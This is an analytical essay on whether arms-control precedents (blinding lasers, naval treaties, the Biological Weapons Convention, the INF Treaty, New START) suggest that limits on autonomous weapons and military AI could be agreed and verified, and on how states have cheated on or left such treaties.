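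The protocol on blinding lasers succeeded in large part because the weapons had little military value. Armies could get much the same effect from dazzlers, lasers that blind for a short time. According to *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch memorandum, some officers were also persuaded that rich countries' militaries would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. The ICRC expected the weapons to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and one of its expert meetings concluded that rich countries would have a monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most.

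The memorandum also claims that nobody ever produced the lasers, which is hard to reconcile with the Chinese newspaper's report. Its claim that nobody had used them in war is better supported. Deterrence played no visible part, and no known breach has harmed anyone. Law seems to have contributed more here than it did to the restraint over gas, mainly by banning the weapon before any army relied on it.

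Moral feeling helped the bans, but it did not depend on how much suffering a weapon caused. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that a laser may lawfully burn a soldier to death but may not be designed to blind him. The ICRC had campaigned against blinding lasers with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have no equally direct image, because the wounds those weapons cause look like any others.

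### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

The table applies Scharre and Lamberth's factors to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people and to a hypothetical ban on AI decision-support systems. They did not rate either ban themselves.

| What helps a limit last | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon seems horrible | Partly: the idea repels many people, but the wounds are ordinary | Barely: it is software that officers use at a desk |
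| It has little military value | No: it can keep attacking when jamming cuts the radio link | No: it speeds up the search for targets |
| The line is clear | Partly: a drone may be able to attack both with and without an operator | No: the same software may sort reports and rank targets |
| Armies can keep to it in battle | Only if operators keep their radio links | Hard to say, since staff may defer to the software |
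| Breaches are visible | Rarely | Almost never |
| Few states have to agree | No | No |

Targeting software seems less horrible than autonomous weapons, and a ban on it would be harder to define and violations harder to detect. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a 19th-century pledge of "no industrialization", a comparison that fits decision-support systems especially well. A narrower rule that software may not order a nuclear launch has better prospects, because it is simple, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and most of them would give up little by accepting it. But Scharre and Lamberth expect that states could not observe whether their rivals were following such a rule.

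Autonomous weapons are harder to judge, and the main disagreement is over whether blinding lasers are a fair comparison. Human Rights Watch argued in its memorandum that both weapons offended public conscience, threatened civilians and would spread to armies that ignore the law. It accepted that autonomous weapons might transform war and that lasers would not have, but concluded that this difference made a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent.

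Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replied that urgency does not make states willing to accept a ban. She combined her own list of factors with Watts's to get twelve, and found that only one, pressure from civil society, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies were already using such weapons, which had unique abilities, such as reacting faster than a human. Nobody had agreed on which systems a ban would cover, and breaches would be hard to detect. She thought autonomous weapons had more in common with crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban, than with blinding lasers.

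Her argument is strong against a ban on the whole class, which is the kind she considered. Armies have since come to rely more on autonomy, which supports her, but the experts' working characterization of September 2026 has made the scope of a ban somewhat clearer. The ICRC's current proposal is also narrower, since it would still allow autonomous attacks on tanks, ships and radars. For attacks on people, a remotely piloted drone can often do the job of an autonomous one, much as a dazzler can replace a blinding laser. But remotely piloted drones fail where jamming cuts the link, so the comparison with lasers grows weaker as jamming spreads.

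Copying the laser protocol's wording may be easier than repeating its success. Scharre and Lamberth think early bans work better when they focus on what a weapon is meant to do, because technical details change. The protocol did this with the words "specifically designed". As their chair understands it, the experts' characterization depends instead on what a system can do, so it would cover many drones that armies bought for other purposes. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" to target people, so it would start from a weapon's intended purpose but also apply to an army that used another weapon that way.

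Crootof favoured a framework treaty with separate protocols over an outright ban, and *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also preferred regulation, drawing on rules that let armies keep using landmines within limits. But rules about how to use a permitted weapon have the worst record in Scharre and Lamberth's survey. Requiring a person to approve every target would put drone crews in the same position as the submarine captains, because an operator who lost the radio link would have to give up the attack to obey. Limits on the area or duration of an attack would be easier to obey. Like the bombing rules, though, they would be matters of degree, and the enemy could mistake a drone that strayed a few kilometres into a town for a deliberate attack on it.

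## What happened when a party to an arms-control treaty cheated or left?

Nobody could hide the gas attack at Ypres or the bombing of Warsaw, but limits on what states build in peacetime are easier to break in secret. Sceptics of a treaty on autonomous weapons fear that a rival would sign it, cheat for years and emerge with an advantage too big to match. Over the past century, several powers have cheated on arms-control treaties or left them, and some gained very little by it.

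### Battleships, cruisers and torpedo boats

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the day. They fixed the navies' total tonnages of these ships in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, stopped building almost all new ones for ten years, and capped later ones at 35,000 tons each. They limited cruisers, which were smaller and faster, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, but did not limit how many a navy could have.

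All five navies then built cruisers close to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan finally capped their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but they exempted surface ships under 600 tons. Japan designed torpedo boats just below that threshold and gave them nearly the armament of a destroyer. The boats were top-heavy, and in March 1934 one of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm and most of its crew died. After each new limit, the navies had competed in whatever it left out. A ban on autonomous weapons that ignored targeting software would invite the same shift, and states could make it without large industrial facilities such as shipyards.

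Japan also cheated on what the treaties did cover. Besides building the oversized cruiser that Downs and colleagues describe, it declared its *Mogami* class at 8,500 tons when the ships weighed well over that. It armed them with 6.1-inch guns, as the London treaty required, but in mountings that could also take 8-inch guns, which it installed once the limits had lapsed. In March 1942 the *Mogami* and its sister ship *Mikuma* helped sink an American and an Australian cruiser in the Sunda Strait. Three months later American carrier aircraft sank the *Mikuma* at Midway.

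Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference held to save the system. In 1937, with the limits gone, it began building the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns. Britain, France and the United States had signed a new treaty that let them build larger ships if a country outside the treaty did. They used this clause in 1938 to raise their own limit to 45,000 tons. That was almost 20,000 tons less than the *Yamato*'s displacement, because Japan had kept the ship's real size secret.

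Underfunding by Congress weakened the US Navy more than Japanese cheating did. For years Congress did not pay for a navy as large as the treaties allowed, and it authorised one only in 1934. The treaties may have made this neglect easier to defend, though the Depression would also explain it. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by about 70%. Japanese planners estimated that their navy had about 70% of American strength in late 1941 and would have about 30% by 1944, so if there was to be a war, they had a reason to start it soon. The end of the limits and the building race that followed therefore put more pressure on Japan to strike first than its cheating had.

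### The Soviet biological programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. His government had concluded that its nuclear weapons were enough to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

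The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, but around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to expand a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant and asked for an explanation in 1980, but some respected Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. Firm evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

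The cheating therefore went on for about 16 years before an insider exposed it. In the prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier, an agreement could not survive a detection lag of even seven periods, yet the United States stayed in the convention. It had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed and did not want them back. The treaty therefore constrained it little, since it would probably have had no biological arsenal in 1980 even without the treaty. But it lacked warning of the Soviet work. Soviet scientists had worked on strains of plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics, and Western armies were poorly prepared for them, though no war tested this weakness.

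Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were also breaking the treaty with a secret programme of their own, until he toured their former facilities in December 1991 and found none. Vaccine laboratories look much like biological weapons laboratories, so American visitors to a Soviet site could not have told at a glance whether it made weapons.

Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1990, but did not raise it publicly while they negotiated with him on other matters. A 1992 agreement to allow visits to Russian, American and British sites broke down within a few years. In compliance reports since 2021, the United States has judged that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

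### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 kept Soviet and American missile defences too small for either country to block the other's retaliation. A country can produce interceptors fairly quickly, but the big radars that guide them take years to build. The negotiators therefore confined early-warning radars to the border, facing outwards, where they are badly placed to direct a defence of the interior. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the example from Chayes and Chayes mentioned earlier, stood far inland.

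American intelligence spotted the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk by satellite in the summer of 1983, years before it could have operated. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and in September 1987 they let a group of American congressmen tour the unfinished building. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

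The United States lost nothing, because the radar never went into service. Washington stayed in the treaty but said it would not conclude a new agreement on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar. Moscow accused the United States of breaking the same rule by modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, which the Americans kept. Without the treaty, the United States would have faced another Soviet radar with no legal ground for demanding its removal.

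The treaty lasted more than a decade after that dispute. It ended in June 2002 because the United States withdrew, with the required six months' notice, to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

### The 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspections ended ten years later.

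Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. In 2018 American intelligence explained how the tests had concealed the missile's purpose. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships by firing it from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Russia flew the 9M729 far beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they allowed Russia to develop a long-range missile that a truck could carry. A government could hide tests of forbidden drone software in a similar way, by testing target selection on one aircraft and the weapon on another.

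The Obama administration raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia denied it and had deployed the missile by early 2017. It claimed that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres and countered that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The NATO allies jointly declared Russia in breach in December 2018. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested its own ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. It could test so soon because the Pentagon had begun research, which the treaty allowed, on such a missile in 2017.

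The American loss in the meantime is hard to measure. The United States could reach the same targets from ships and aircraft, but Russia had gained a mobile missile that is difficult to find and can strike much of Europe. In late 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country. American commanders also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a member.

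### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans these weapons completely and set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to inspect declared stocks and factories. Syria joined in 2013, under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

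Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it believed the attack had come. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate that November. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention responded in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW itself assign blame for chemical attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW's head said there might be more than 100 sites to examine.

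Syria's breaches killed civilians and rebels who had no chemical weapons to retaliate with. The victims of chemical attacks in Ethiopia and China before the Second World War had none either. No other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention lost a military advantage because of the breaches. The disarmament was still useful, since Syria hid some of its sarin but gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it could have used.

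Russia finished destroying its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 someone used Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including Russia, added the Novichok family to its list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. American officials have also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian trenches, and Dutch and German intelligence services said in 2025 that Russian use of chemical weapons was widespread. Russia denies these accusations.

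Other members did not rearm in response to these breaches. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) records that the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, five years after Salisbury. Gas is of little use against protected troops, so members lost little military strength by keeping to the ban, but an army that depended on drones would lose more by keeping to a ban on them.

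### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and own 800 launchers in all. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the cap on reserve launchers was meant to prevent breakout, in which a country quickly deploys hundreds of spare launchers.

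Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty by five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) cites the unsatisfactory way some parts of the treaty had worked. In 2023, Moscow had also demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine.

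The United States reciprocated only in part. It withheld its twice-yearly data, most notifications and the flight data from its missile tests, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The State Department described these steps as proportionate and reversible, and said the United States had stayed within the limits on warheads and launchers. In 2024 it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the time. It based this judgement on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

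In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year if the United States did. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). For the first time since 1972, no treaty capped the two countries' strategic arsenals. Six days later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, the American official in charge of arms control, said he knew of no gentlemen's agreement to that effect, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

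Both countries could deploy more warheads without building new missiles, because many of their missiles carry fewer than they can hold. The Federation of American Scientists has estimated how many warheads each country could add.

| Force | Possible addition | Speed or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | Needs money and crews; reloading 50 empty silos would take years |
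| American submarines | 400 to 500 warheads | Many months, as each submarine returns to port |
| American bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Days or weeks for the hundreds stored at bomber bases |
| Russian land-based missiles | About 400 warheads | Constraints similar to the American ones |
| Russian submarines | 200 to 300 warheads | Full loads leave commanders fewer choices of target |
| Russian bombers | Hundreds of weapons | Relatively quick |

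If both countries expanded their arsenals as much as possible, the arsenals could nearly double, though the federation thinks this highly unlikely. New START could at least slow a breakout by limiting the number of launchers. Such a limit would not slow a breakout with drones that are restricted only by their orders.

Neither side had announced a large build-up by the end of 2026, but the Pentagon was revising its nuclear plans. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), the new guidance may put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, a mission that has long driven both sides to build more. It would also give the president more options for limited use of smaller, tactical nuclear weapons. These changes could slow an arms race but make the first use of nuclear weapons in a regional war more likely, so arms-race stability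 might again improve while crisis stability declines.

Talks between the two governments had not restarted by August, when a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Trump wanted a better treaty that included China, but China refused, saying its arsenal is far smaller. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States.

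The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for 80 minutes. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found no steps towards limits in their joint statement. Xi may have left an opening by not repeating China's usual condition that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins any talks. But Trump told Fox News that Beijing would stop building only if he cut 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard.

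Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result useful but "woefully insufficient" in Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have held formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

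### False security, or time and information

The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) notes that some Americans think arms control does little to restrain adversaries and restrains their own forces too much, while many others value it for making rivals more predictable and planning easier. NIPP (2026), a think tank in Virginia that is sceptical of treaties with Russia, argued that Putin's offer of an extension without verification would have let Russia pose as a responsible nuclear power and cheat at little risk while the United States kept its word.

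A treaty creates false security only if the side that obeys it lowers its guard because it trusts the treaty. The Soviet biological weapons programme comes closest, since Western governments knew little about what they might face. But they had no inspections to rely on, and some of their officials had been suspicious since 1979. American budgets in the 1920s and early 1930s are a weaker example. The United States knew of the INF Treaty breach for years before it left the treaty, and had already begun work on a missile of its own.

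New START does not fit NIPP's description very well. Russia seriously breached the treaty by stopping inspections and data exchanges, but its estimated excess of warheads was small. The American complaint about weapons outside the treaty is stronger. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". According to The Washington Times (2026), he said Russia had expanded its stock of those weapons despite an understanding from the early 1990s to cut them sharply. As with cruisers in the 1920s, the competition had moved to weapons the treaty did not limit.

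Detecting a breach does not stop it. An American statement to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, recalled the strategist Fred Iklé's 1961 argument that whether a cheat gains in the end depends on what happens to it after discovery. The INF case supports him. Five years passed between Washington's public accusation and its exit, and in that time Russia went from testing the missile to deploying it. Leaving the treaty did not let the United States match Russia's deployment quickly either. The American army first sent a launcher for missiles of this range abroad in April 2024, to the Philippines, almost five years after the treaty ended.

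In the same statement, the United States conceded that New START's inspections and data exchanges had been useful and had helped keep the two countries' deployed forces in balance. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* argues more broadly that agreements at their best help countries avoid costly build-ups. The INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe for about 25 years, and the Washington Naval Treaty's battleship limits held for 14. In both cases, the side that complied also faced fewer of its rival's weapons during that time.

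A treaty also gives governments grounds to accuse a rival, but only if they can show a breach. The State Department reserves the word "violation" for cases in which it has reached a finding, and uses "compliance concern" where the facts or the law remain uncertain. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a building whose distance from the border anyone could measure. If a treaty on autonomous weapons required "context-appropriate" control, most suspicions would probably remain concerns, and allies would be slow to act on them.

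### Whether breaches spread

Governments and legislators have sometimes cited a rival's breaches as a reason to oppose or leave an agreement. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START "naive" because Russia "cannot be trusted". Trump's first administration gave Russian violations of the INF Treaty as its reason for leaving it, and did the same with the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

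Governments have more often continued to make and keep other agreements. Reagan signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while he was still demanding an answer about the Krasnoyarsk radar. The first President Bush signed a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, almost two years after Pasechnik had told the British about Biopreparat. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature within a year of Yeltsin's admission. Biden extended New START 18 months after the INF Treaty ended. Even after Russia suspended New START, the United States kept giving it advance notice of missile launches and large bomber exercises under agreements from 1988 and 1989.

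A lawful exit from a treaty can do more damage than a breach. According to Kommersant's *Правила Судного дня*, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia gave that exit as its reason for no longer being bound by START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range weapons. START II had never taken effect, but it would have abolished land-based missiles with several warheads, and Russia kept them.

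Disputes unrelated to compliance have harmed arms control at least as much as violations have. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the second strategic arms limitation treaty in 1979, but the Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan and the US Senate never ratified the treaty. Both countries still largely kept to its limits for years. The United States broke off strategic stability talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. China held nuclear talks with the United States in 2023 but did not continue them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

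For most of the Cold War, both superpowers tried to keep arms control separate from their other disputes. Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, rejected that practice in 2023, and in February 2026 he said that even a dialogue on strategic stability would require far-reaching changes in American policy towards Russia. By that reasoning, Moscow could suspend a protocol on autonomous weapons over sanctions or arms deliveries to Ukraine, even if both sides were complying with it. If New START is a guide, the two sides would stop exchanging information first.

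## Could anyone tell whether a rival was breaking a limit on military AI?

Arms inspectors have mostly checked things they can count or measure, such as missiles in silos or drums of chemicals. A limit on military AI may depend on software that nobody can see from outside. A drone that can keep following a truck after jamming cuts its radio link already has a camera, a computer and a program that recognises trucks, and it could use them to pick a truck for itself. The only difference between a remotely piloted weapon and an autonomous one may be a setting that makes the drone wait for an operator's approval. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a vehicle's sensors may be visible while its algorithm is not.

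An army could change a weapon's settings after the inspectors leave, and breaking a rule about human judgement may leave no trace on the weapon.

### What inspectors could see under earlier treaties

New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be at bases with weapons in service, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Up to eight others dealt with missiles, launchers and bombers out of service. Inspectors could check each missile's unique identifying number against lists the two governments exchanged twice a year. The host learned which base the inspectors wanted to see only after they had arrived in the country, and then had to stop moving missiles there.

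If one side had secretly overloaded 20% of its missiles, ten random warhead counts a year would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). This works because nobody can unload a field of missiles in a few hours. But if an army could radio the permitted software to its drones before the inspectors arrived and restore the forbidden version afterwards, even a thousand checks might find nothing.

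Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the OPCW watched members destroy their declared stocks. They also visited about 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic, though most factories could receive no more than two visits a year. They can set their instruments to report only chemicals on the convention's lists, which protects information about a company's other products. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

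Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detectors used to check compliance with the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Researchers can study a neural network from the inside, but their methods are not yet good enough to convince every expert about what the network will do.

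### Proving compliance without exposing weaknesses

A state that wants to prove its good faith can open its bases. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out to explain why states seldom do. In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period, a secret effort succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability τ. Compliance is the better choice when

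d[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ dλG − k.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, d is the weight a state gives the next period. S is what both sides save when the agreement prevents an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying to build it. The left side is the reward that the cheat risks losing, and the right side is its temptation. Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough monitoring to make the left side larger the transparency requirement.

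Admitting inspectors raises τ, but inspectors may also learn things unrelated to the agreement, such as how well a base is defended or how little ammunition it holds. Coe and Vaynman therefore add a security requirement that the watcher must not learn so much that it would rather attack or arm than keep the agreement. If no level of openness meets both requirements, there will be no agreement.

The model also shows that software is hard to limit because a project can succeed before anyone detects it. The chance of this is λ / [λ + τ(1 − λ)]. Suppose the watcher has a 20% chance each month of detecting an unfinished project (τ = 0.2). A warship programme with a 2% chance of success each month (λ = 0.02) would succeed before being detected about 9% of the time. A software project with a 90% chance of success each month (λ = 0.9) would do so about 98% of the time. Even if the watcher were certain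 to detect an unfinished project, the software project would succeed first 90% of the time.

Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement could limit even a weapon that a state could build very quickly, provided that monitoring were perfect and openness were harmless. If one state broke the limit, its rival would learn of the breach at once and be no worse off than if the two had never agreed. But this assumes that the rival could respond as fast as it could have without the agreement. An army that had closed its autonomous weapons programme to comply would respond more slowly.

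Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support the trade-off. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of his bodyguards. Saddam feared that inspections would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown France how weak the British army was. Warships were easier to limit because spies could watch the shipyards. Spies could miss modest cheating, such as Japan's oversized cruisers, but governments expected to notice large violations.

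The INF Treaty negotiators found a way to check compliance without opening every sensitive site to inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether each missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles.

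A drone's software is hard to check in this way. Inspectors would need its code, its performance records and its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a neural network behaves). An enemy with that information could work out which decoys or paint would fool the drone, and the same program might guide permitted missiles too. Inspecting AI decision-support systems would be riskier, since they run on networks that hold intelligence reports and war plans.

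### Telling weapons from civilian technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied which properties make some technologies harder to limit. They rated 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, judging by a technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between the two. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely at a technology with low distinguishability, and they will see more secrets when they do if it is also highly integrated.

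| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian technology** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell from civilian technology** | Nuclear technology and chemicals: agreements, often with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons and space systems since 1970: almost no agreements |

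Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of the table the "dead zone". The one major agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections. American and Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it. Washington insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. The Reagan administration also concluded that inspections would expose too much about American satellites.

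Military technology can become easier to distinguish from civilian technology. In the early 1960s, Soviet military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks in 1964 on freezing missile numbers failed when Moscow rejected inspections. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting military missiles in underground silos, which looked nothing like space launch pads, and it agreed with the United States on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' new appearance. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, armies could make a limit on AI weapons easier to check by keeping those weapons in separate units with distinctive equipment, though few armies would want to make their best drones easy for an enemy to identify.

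Vaynman and Volpe predict that military AI will fall into the dead zone, but they could not test this with their data, which leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. Only five technologies are in the zone, and armies may have refused to limit some of them simply because they were useful. Still, the scheme probably understates the difficulty for autonomous weapons, because it is based on whether inspectors can tell a military drone from a civilian one. A ban on autonomous weapons would require them to tell an autonomous military drone from a human-controlled one. Decision-support software seems to score worse on both scales, because a program that ranks targets may differ little from one that sorts business records.

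### Checking the weapon and its records

The researchers Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed that armies keep sealed records of each engagement. Such a system could work as follows:

1. When an operator approves an attack, the weapon's control station saves the video, the operator's commands and the time of each.
2. A program computes a hash of the record, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the record.
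3. The army sends the hash to an international body and keeps the record itself secret.
4. If another state complains about an attack, the body asks for the record, computes the hash again and compares the two.

This would catch an army that rewrote a record after a complaint, or had no record of an attack that others could prove. It would miss a record that was false from the start, such as one where the software had entered an approval that nobody gave. Even a genuine record could show that an officer pressed a button without showing that the officer had thought about the target. Releasing records might also reveal how well the army's cameras work, so governments would probably release few of them during a war.

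Inspectors could instead examine the weapon's code and test results, an approach Lamberth and Scharre discuss, drawing partly on a 2021 report by Matthew Mittelsteadt. Inspectors could find a forbidden function in the software the army showed them, or see in tests that a drone attacked without approval, but they might miss behaviour that appears only in untested conditions. Methods that confirm what a program does without revealing its code might one day reduce the risk of exposing secrets, but the army could still replace the software the day after an inspection.

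Lamberth and Scharre suggest two remedies for this. One is a device on each weapon that would alert inspectors whenever the weapon's software changed. It would report innocent updates as well as secret ones, and an alert on the eve of a war could convince a rival that an attack was coming. The other is to store the permitted program in hardware that nobody can rewrite, so that changing it would require new chips.

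If swapping a chip took 20 minutes, 100 technicians could convert 10,000 drones in roughly four eight-hour days. The army would also have to make or buy 10,000 chips beforehand, which a rival's spies could look for, but chips are easier to hide than missiles.

### Checking hardware, behaviour and wreckage

A rule could forbid weapons with no operator link. An armed drone without a radio receiver or control cable cannot receive a person's approval after launch, so a captured one would be strong evidence of a breach. But a drone with a receiver may also be able to attack without approval, and this rule would not cover it.

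Lamberth and Scharre describe broader rules that limit size, weight, range or payload. If states feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such a ban would make forbidden drones detectable in storage as well as in use. But it would also take away the remotely piloted drones that armies depend on, and soldiers could still arm civilian drones by attaching grenades.

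States could also regulate machine behavior that other states can observe. Rules might specify how close an uncrewed ship may come to another country's vessels, or how it must signal before using force. A navy could check compliance with its own radar and cameras, without knowing which algorithm steered the ship. This method would not work for software in a nuclear launch system.

Investigators can examine an attack after it happens. Wreckage may contain a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, and sometimes a chip from which specialists can recover the software. This evidence can support a plausible account of what a drone did, as it did after the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Examination works less well when the drone destroys itself, when the attacker holds the ground, or when the drone could operate with or without a person. Vaynman and Volpe think that, for technologies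 such as AI, states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, but they admit that other states can then respond only after the damage.

### Watching large computing facilities

Developers train the most advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips that run for weeks. Governments could track these chips because few companies can make them and the buildings that house them use a lot of electricity. Tracking them might reveal that a rival was training a very large model for planning or intelligence.

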